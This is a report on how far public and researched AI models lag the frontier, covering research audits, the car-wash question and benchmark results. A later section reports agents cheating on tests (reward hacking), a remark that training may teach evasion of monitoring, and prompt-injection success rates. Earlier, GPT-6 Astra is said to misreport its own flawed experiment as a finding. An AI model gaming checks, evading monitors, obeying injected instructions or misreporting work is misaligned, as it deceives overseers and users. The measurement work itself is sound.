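Outsiders can't credit this result mainly to a stronger model without knowing how much computing Anthropic used. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* notes that AI companies will need to share what they tried, what resisted attack and how much effort each attempt took.

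Computing power clearly mattered for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of 8 September, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, a combined 880,000 hours of work. Assuming that each agent wrote 50 tokens a second throughout, they would have produced 158 billion tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million, that output would cost a customer about $7.9 million.

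Repeated attempts help a great deal when a computer can check the proofs. If each independent attempt had one chance in 10,000 of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.1% after ten attempts and about 63% after 10,000, with the same model. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's agents may have shared their progress rather than working independently. Human ideas may also have contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

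### How long the public waits

Few companies publish the date on which staff start using a model. These cases give partial evidence:

| Model | Earliest known use | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Public demonstration, December 2024 | April 2025, in a different version | About 4 months |
| Mythos class | Staff use, 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 105 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | At least 13 days |
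| Fable 5.2 | Early access, before 6 November 2026 | Later in November 2026 | Unknown, possibly weeks |

Mythos is the only case with dates for both internal use and public release, and even there the public got a newer model than the one staff first used. Partners got access six weeks after staff did. If GPT-5.6 also spent six weeks in use inside OpenAI before its preview, it reached the public about eight weeks after staff first used it. A reasonable estimate for the usual wait between internal use and public release is therefore two to four months, though anything from one to six would be unsurprising. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so the 105 days in that case may be longer than usual, but companies may also keep some models for months without ever announcing them.

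At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a lead of two to four months equals about 2 to 5 points. Based on METR's doubling time, the internal model could finish tasks about one and a half to two times as long as those the public model could finish. A sudden jump such as Mythos Preview's would make the gap larger.

Free users wait even longer. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna was about five months behind the best public model, which would put it seven to nine months behind the best internal model. These estimates exclude abilities that companies block in public versions, such as writing exploits.

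### What outsiders can check

A published proof is strong evidence whoever or whatever produced it. Physical Superintelligence released its proof as a file for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Infobae reports that two independent versions of Lean accepted the proof and that anyone can repeat the check. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the file matches the original conjecture, and one of the theorems relies on a result by other researchers that the startup didn't put into Lean. According to UA.News, Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture, considers the proof correct though he doesn't fully understand it. 72news.ru (2026) reports that four Stanford researchers have explained the argument in detail.

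Anthropic also published machine-checked proofs of its lattice results. Readers can't learn from the proofs how many attempts failed, what the work cost or how much people guided it. They also can't use the proofs to confirm Anthropic's statement that it tried to turn the algorithm into a practical threat and couldn't, since others may succeed where its models failed. The review panel expects improvements to the attack.

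When there is no proof to check, the next-best evidence comes from an independent tester with access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that in one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The public has to trust the institute's account, though the institute does not sell AI models.

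A company's own benchmark scores are harder to rely on. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because those results depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers don't have. It found similar practices across the industry.

Staff impressions are weaker evidence still, even when the staff are honest. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The company investigated and concluded that the claims "have not held up", according to a passage quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Outsiders learned of the mistake only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Fable 5.2 is now on sale, so outside researchers can try it on their own problems and report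 both its failures and its successes.

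## Old and cheap models in research and public debate

Few people test AI systems themselves before forming an opinion about them. Many rely on published research, often through a news story or a summary written for their profession. But researchers frequently test old or small models and then draw conclusions about "AI" in general. People who rely on this research may therefore be judging AI by models weaker than those in free chatbots.

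### From a test to a headline

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical 2026 study in which researchers give medical cases to GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, without worked examples, reasoning, tools or web search. The model does badly, and the researchers conclude in their abstract that large language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both concludes that AI can't diagnose patients.

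The result may be correct for GPT-4o mini. But the model was old by 2026, and it was weaker than the full GPT-4o even when new. A reasoning model with a search tool might have scored much higher. The doctor can't take this into account, because the abstract leaves out the model's name and settings.

Real papers show similar delays. *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) reported how ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.5 answered questions from eye doctors' training material. OpenAI had released GPT-4 almost three years earlier. *Information Extraction of Doctoral Theses Using Two Different Large Language Models* (December 2025) describes GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as "recent", although GPT-4o was 19 months old.

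Both papers at least name their models. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* also lists the exact version of each model, and the reasoning effort for some, so a reader can still work out years later which systems produced its results.

### How far behind the tested models are

To find out how common the problem is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law, education or programming. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate:

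gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

For the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap was 10.45 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind. About 17% of papers tested the best model available, while a quarter tested models more than 16.7 points behind.

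The gap also grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, because researchers moved to newer models only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier advanced. But the median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 for 2025 onwards. It probably narrowed in 2024 because GPT-4, the most commonly tested model that year, was still close to the frontier when many of those researchers ran their tests.

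Education papers had the largest median gap, at 12.63 points, and papers on scientific reasoning had the smallest, at 3.09. The gap was 12.63 points for journal articles but only 2.91 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. This last difference is probably exaggerated. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Preprints usually appear sooner after the test than journal articles do, so the assumed date is likely to be too early for many of them, which makes the models they tested look closer to the frontier than they were.

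### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. The odds of such a conclusion rose 23% with each year of publication.

They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the abstracts and compared a sample of its answers with labels from two human coders. It detected about 75% of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. A simple correction for these errors is:

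true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The model flagged about 42% of all abstracts, so the formula gives (0.42 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05), or 53%, close to the result of the more detailed method. The estimate also depends on human judgement, since it would be 50.2% with one coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% with the other's.

Researchers who test several of the best models from different companies have some basis for general conclusions about AI, while those who test one small model have very little. The 52.5% figure includes both. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also counted papers with three problems at once: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or unreported settings, and a general conclusion without a human comparison. In the fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. The share rises to 36.8% if either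 a general conclusion or a missing comparison counts as the third problem.

### How reliable the ten-point gap is

The size of the gap depends on several guesses, most importantly about the test date, which only 18.4% of the full texts state. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is just 3.52 points, or between three and four months. These papers may not be typical, since researchers who state the date may be more careful than most. But the assumed delay of 180 days may also be too short for papers that don't state a date.

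The table shows how the median changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the publication date | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" without a version matched to a model by date | 9.01 |
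| Papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version excluded | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" without a version means OpenAI's best model in the app | 2.21 |
| The model furthest behind in each paper, instead of the best | 14.01 |

The 3.83 in the third row is probably too low. Many of the tested models didn't exist a year before publication, so the calculation treats them as tested on their release dates, when even an ordinary model is closest to the frontier. The 14.84 is roughly how far behind the frontier the tested model already was when readers first saw the paper, or about 14 months at the frontier's pace.

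Another guess in the main estimate is that papers that mention only "ChatGPT" tested GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, regardless of when the test took place. This affects 1,897 papers, including many with very large gaps. Of the 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 counted as testing GPT-3.5 or something older, only 207 name such a model.

The full text names the OpenAI model in 189 of the papers that say "ChatGPT" in the abstract. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 of these and did not affect it in the other 70. Matching "ChatGPT" to a model by date makes the gap too small, since many researchers who ran tests after GPT-4o came out were still using an older model.

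A typical gap of about 4 to 9 points seems more likely than 10.45, though this range is also uncertain. Taking the best model from each paper makes the main estimate smaller, and the search probably missed about 40% of relevant papers, which seem to be slightly further behind. The human coders also agreed less often than planned about which model a paper mainly tested. The research plan required a pause when this happened, but the work continued. The gap is still positive in every version of the analysis, including those that use two other measures of capability.

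Gringras and Salahshoor had also expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Their main test found no good evidence of this. The negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

As with a poor set-up, an old model matters more for negative results, since a newer one may succeed where it failed. But the newer model may fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A paper that tested GPT-4o may still be right about today's best models, but the gap between them is a reason to repeat the test.

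### Small models and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the model that was at the frontier when the test was run. Tier lag occurs when the company had released a stronger model in the same family within 90 days of the tested one. The third part is missing information about settings, which is published research's counterpart to the elicitation gap that evaluators try to close.

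The analysis covers 4,014 papers for which a stronger sibling model was found, with a median tier lag of 12.63 points. In 2,588 of them, the comparison was between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were roughly what free users and subscribers, respectively, got from ChatGPT in 2023. The median is sensitive to the dates and index used. The data put those two models exactly 90 days apart, but using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart and lowers the median to 8.54. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier lag is zero. The analysis can't show how common tier lag is, because it includes only cases where a stronger sibling existed.

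The evidence on missing settings is stronger because it doesn't depend on a capability score. Of the papers on models that can reason, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts report whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools report whether the model had any. About 72% describe how the researchers worded or structured their prompts. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) report every setting that applies to their model. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

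To illustrate how much these choices might matter together, Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8% with extensive reasoning. They multiply this by nine factors, each an estimate of the share of the score left after one downgrade. The final score is 9.9%, or about 0.12 of the original. They give four of the factors individually and note what else changed in each comparison:

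| Downgrade | Share of score kept | Model change in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Harness | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

These four factors multiply to 0.29, and the other five to about 0.42. Each of the four also includes the effect of switching to a weaker or different model, so none measures only the effect it is named for. The harness factor, for example, includes any improvement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet over its predecessor. Only the first three factors were measured directly on this test. The other six are estimates based on the nearest public comparisons.

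Multiplying the factors also assumes that they act independently. In practice, more time to reason may partly make up for a missing tool, and a tool may be useless without a harness that can run it.

The result also depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, the drop from 80.8% to 9.9% corresponds to a fixed gap in capability. On an easier test with an equally steep curve, where the strong model scores 99%, the same gap would leave the weak model with about 72%, which is almost three-quarters of the strong model's score instead of an eighth. The figure of 0.12 shows that many small disadvantages can add up to a very large one, but it can't be used to discount a published result.

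### What two medical audits found

Doctors and regulators rely on the medical literature for decisions about patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and the rest used simulated cases or exam-style questions. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models tested.

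The models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. That share depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. Because it averages results over nearly four years of models, from before GPT-4 until after GPT-5, it doesn't show how often current AI outperforms humans.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the models' age rather than their capability. Using 11,628 records from a medical database, they calculated the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The average gap rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

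Some of that increase was inevitable, because a model that a company has stopped updating gets three months older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average age would have risen by 0.75 quarters per quarter. It rose by 0.33, so switching to newer models offset 56% of the ageing.

Their measure and the one in *Frontier Lag* differ in that one uses a model's age and the other its capability. A study of a month-old small model has almost no lag by age but may be far behind in capability. The measure by age also includes the time a paper spends in peer review, which the ECI gap tries to exclude. Both groups nevertheless found that the distance is growing.

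Randomised trials, generally the strongest kind of medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Only half of the trials specified which version of the model they used, while 83% of studies that compared several models did.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model rather than the time a trial takes. They point out that 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, and that among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. But a trial can count as a study of a discontinued family because it took so long. If a trial began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and appeared in 2026, OpenAI may have dropped the model while the trial was running. Looking only at families still in development therefore removes many of the slowest trials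 from the comparison, and only 22 randomised trials remained in it.

Their practical suggestion is still a good one. Researchers could design a trial that lets them replace the model with a newer one. The trial would then test a way of using AI in a clinic instead of one product that will soon be outdated. This would make the statistics harder, since the model used would differ between patients treated early and late in the trial.

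Combining studies can obscure which model was tested, even when each study identifies its model clearly. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about a review of language models in mental health care, points out that "GPT-4" referred to a series of versions that behaved differently. GPT-4's accuracy on a test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agree in *Authors' Reply* that one label can cover several versions, and say they grouped the models as closely as the original studies allowed. A pooled average for "GPT-4" may therefore not describe any version that patients or doctors used.

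Cost is now a weak explanation for the use of old and small models in many studies. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, an answer with 10,000 reasoning tokens costs about 42 cents, so a study with 300 questions would cost around $126. At least a quarter of the studies that Chen and colleagues found had samples smaller than 30, and each of those would cost less than $13 at one answer per case.

Price can matter for large projects. At 42 cents each, 112,303 records would cost $47,000, and Gringras and Salahshoor chose DeepSeek V4 Flash partly because it cost about 7% as much per token as the small OpenAI model they had planned to use. For smaller studies, slow publication, privacy rules about patient data and a habit of using ChatGPT may matter more than price. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate how much each cause contributes, but they propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, that would at least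 make the choice of model visible.

### When the free product is the right subject

Testing the strongest model would be a mistake in research on what ordinary people get from AI products. The best-known example of such research is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of answers to news questions by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. It covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity because those are probably what most people use.

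In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked each assistant 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and at least a minor one in 81%.

The 45% counts answers with a significant problem of any kind, not just factual errors. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and includes claims that the cited page doesn't support and answers with no sources at all. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and significant missing context 14%. Each broadcaster had also asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Most users don't do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

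Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in the world that spring. The free assistant's poor result came mainly from how it handled sources, and is weak evidence of how capable Google's best model was.

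The assistants struggled most with stories that were changing quickly or that required them to separate fact from opinion. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC published an earlier test in February 2025. On the BBC's own questions and ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the second round. Free versions were apparently new in the second round, so the two rounds may not have tested the same kind of product. If the first round included paid versions, the real improvement was probably larger.

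These results are good evidence about free assistants in mid-2025, but EBU's public claims were broader. On its web page for the study, EBU says it found that "AI routinely misrepresents news content". In the press release, EBU (2025) quotes its media director, Jean Philip De Tender, calling the failings systemic. The problems appeared in every language and country studied, so the results support that description for the four free products, but they can't show whether a subscriber using a stronger model with more reasoning would have had the same problems.

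The figures also stayed in use as the products changed. In July 2026 the EBU called for new rules on AI at a United Nations event in Geneva. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, with the study's date. By then OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's free default model at least five times.

Later tests of the same kind suggest that the problems persist. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

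The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes mixed results on 22 of these questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive political questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from one day to the next, which a test that asks each question only once would miss.

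### Whether the product people use shapes their opinion

People who use only free products probably underestimate the best AI, as Karpathy suggested about users of the free voice mode. But in BBC research published alongside the news study, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Many people therefore trusted these products more than the journalists' ratings justified.

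The same person can make both errors, trusting a free assistant's news summary without checking it while believing that AI could never prove a new theorem. People trust a summary partly because it sounds confident and fluent, and a small model can write as fluently as a large one. A user who never checks the sources won't notice most of the mistakes that the journalists found.

AI mistakes that people do notice can also damage trust in the sources the AI draws on. In the same survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

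The published BBC figures don't separate free users from subscribers, so they can't show whether the product makes a difference. A survey could ask people which plan and model they use, then have them predict whether the best current AI can complete tasks with known results. The answers would show who expects too much and who expects too little. But subscribers might differ from free users because people who already think highly of AI are more willing to pay for it. To test whether the product itself changes expectations, researchers could give subscriptions to a random half of a group of free users and ask everyone for the same predictions a few months later.

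## Weaknesses that the strongest models share

A subscription to the best model would show many people that AI can do more than they thought, but it wouldn't remove every fault they complain about. Andrej Karpathy made both points in April 2026, in the post that criticised ChatGPT's weak voice mode. He thought many people had tried a free chatbot the year before and still judged AI by its blunders, while others had paid for the latest agents, used them for programming, mathematics or research, and seen enormous progress. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that these two groups are talking past each other.

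Karpathy thought that even someone with a $200 subscription would see less improvement in search, writing and advice than in technical work. One reason is the commercial value of programming. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A computer can check code automatically, but a person or another model has to judge whether advice about a difficult colleague was wise, which is slower and less dependable. The Decoder mentions rumours from the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", which would make this kind of training work in every field. By April 2026 nothing concrete had come of them.

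If chatbots failed only because free models are outdated, the best models should do well at almost any task, but if training also matters, they should still be weak at tasks where results are hard to check. One wrong answer from a chatbot rarely shows which explanation is right, as a famous question about a car wash illustrates.

### The car-wash question

Early in 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes how sceptics on social media took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent.

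*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to "salience bias". The question states the distance but doesn't mention that the user needs to bring the car, and the models respond to the stated number.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times through Opper, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. He used no system prompt and made each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

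| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 1 to 8 | 15 | GPT-5 (7), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4), DeepSeek v3.2 (1) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Of the 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right. When 10,000 people saw the same question and the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Only seven models did better.

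The results don't closely track general capability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and very cheap model, was right every time, while the far stronger GPT-5.2 never was. A right answer could be luck. In an earlier single run, Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument and recommended walking. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a model that fails one time in five still has an 11% chance of being right all ten times.

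Wunderlich used the models' default settings. Christopher Horrocks tested consumer apps with different reasoning settings, using a similar question about a car wash 100 feet away. Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, reports 89 runs between 22 March and 3 May 2026, of which 34 gave the wrong answer. These are some of the results from May:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
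| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | Walk | Drive |
| GPT-5.4 | Walk | Walk |
| Grok 4.3 | Drive | Drive |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Walk | Walk |
| Kimi K2.6 | Walk | Walk |

Claude Opus 4.7, which set its own amount of reasoning, also answered "drive." Grok on its automatic setting, which most users would get, reasoned for two seconds and answered "walk." With reasoning off, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, which suggests one shared response more than four separate failures. Each result comes from a single run, so some might change if the test were repeated.

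The surrounding product can change the answer too. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft Copilot, where Horrocks had added an instruction to ignore the web and the user's files. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) shows a stronger effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt contained only instructions to work through the problem in a set order, the model was right in all 100 runs of a follow-up test. When the same instructions were placed in two longer prompts like those in real products, it was right in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

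These results contradict Wunderlich's conclusion that the 33 models that never gave the right answer can't access it. GPT-5.2 was one of the 33, and it gave the right answer in another app and with reasoning switched on.

There is little evidence on whether the best models of late 2026 still make the mistake. Horrocks's runs ended before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 came out. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later but undated poll of 50 models, recorded 36 of 49 votes for walking, but such polls mix strong and weak models. A right answer from Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would also be weaker evidence than in February, because the question is now so well known that developers may have trained their models on it. Horrocks raises this possibility about Claude. A new question with the same structure would be a better test.

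### Which failures disappear in stronger models

Some failures disappear in stronger models, some become rarer, and some affect every model tested so far. The conclusions we can draw about AI from a product's mistake depend on which kind of failure it is.

By May 2026, the best models had almost stopped making the car-wash mistake, at least when they reasoned. If a free chatbot still makes it, that is mostly because of the model and setting the company chose. Similarly, Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its tests of real work because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

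The strongest models still make factual errors, though less often. In OpenAI's August comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about a third as many faulty answers as the old default model for free users.

AI agents still fail at most freelance projects, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives them real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the test came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. By October 2026 the top models managed about a fifth, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. At that rate, a client would still reject about four projects in five. The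 newer models also had better harnesses, which account for part of the improvement.

All models can therefore share a failure in June that the best ones no longer have a year later. Scoring also matters, because if a test passes only perfect work, every model may fail it even as their work steadily improves.

### Work that is hard to check

The clearest recent example of a shared weakness is that every model Epoch AI tested on its own work fell short, on average, of the standard it sets for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which staff do regularly and which include designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the models' output as they would a human colleague's, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task over. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

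A careful employee would probably have noticed some of the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. The models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, as one would expect from Karpathy's argument.

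None of the six models in Hong's November round met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same between the two rounds, Fable gained 17 points within weeks and Astra gained none. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is a lower standard.

The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by humans. This makes the weakness harder to fix, because an agent that can't recognise a poor chart gains little from trying again. Epoch AI set the standard and graded the work, though, so a less demanding employer might have accepted some of it.

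Other tests of office work have had similar results. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, contains projects that would take several weeks, with the necessary facts scattered across thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

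The 3% is consistent with a model meeting most of the criteria, though a client may need all of them. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each of them 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time.

Weak models often missed the relevant files or produced something unusable. Strong models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could only have found by combining several sources. A busy manager could easily overlook such mistakes. Journalists found a similar problem in free assistants in 2025, when 14% of answers to news questions lacked important context. This may therefore reflect a real weakness of AI, even though the journalists tested free products.

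Research without a clear answer is even harder for these models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with a team at Princeton and elsewhere, asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. The team gave each question to a frontier agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. Those researchers then reviewed the results and rejected both.

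*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. But the logs show the same lack of judgement that Epoch AI found in other tasks.

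The business professor Ethan Mollick reached a more favourable conclusion after trying Fable 5.2 before its launch. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes a website the model made about a literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked it himself and with other AI models and found no major errors. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game. Fable fixed such problems in minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

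Mollick also asked the model for an original paper on entrepreneurship. It chose a good question about the cost of registering a company, but the paper grew to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had asked it to preregister the study, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. He thinks the best models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. The failures on Epoch AI's tasks suggest he is mostly right, though GPT-6 Astra made a plain factual error when it misread an experiment.

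### Cheating and hidden instructions

Training on automatic checks can teach a model to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in some of METR's tests. The same training can produce both this habit and the skills that the programmers Karpathy describes admire.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing results from testing AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, published in October, measures much the same thing.

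| Model | Cheating in Gray Swan's test | Cheating in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

The Gray Swan figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the CheatBench figures come from IT Brew, which doesn't specify which versions of Grok and Gemini the center tested. Broadly the same companies' models cheat most in both tests, but the rates differ. Both tests use situations that encourage cheating, so the 62.8% figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't show how often it cheats on ordinary work.

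Such large differences between companies suggest that developers can reduce cheating a great deal, but no model in these figures reached zero. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. With 20 chances a day, a model that takes 0.8% of them would cheat at least once on about 15% of days, and a model that takes 4.1% would do so on 57%.

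A model might also score low partly because it hides its cheating better. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that some training may accidentally teach models to evade monitoring. He also said simple instructions, such as telling an agent to do its own work, sometimes reduce cheating.

Gray Swan's tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The two most resistant models, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, followed such instructions within 15 attacks in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated far more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Knowing a model's general capability isn't enough to infer how safely it will behave as an agent.

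### The same question five times

A single test score can hide how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In the AA-AnalystAgent test, models must find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

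If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, then:

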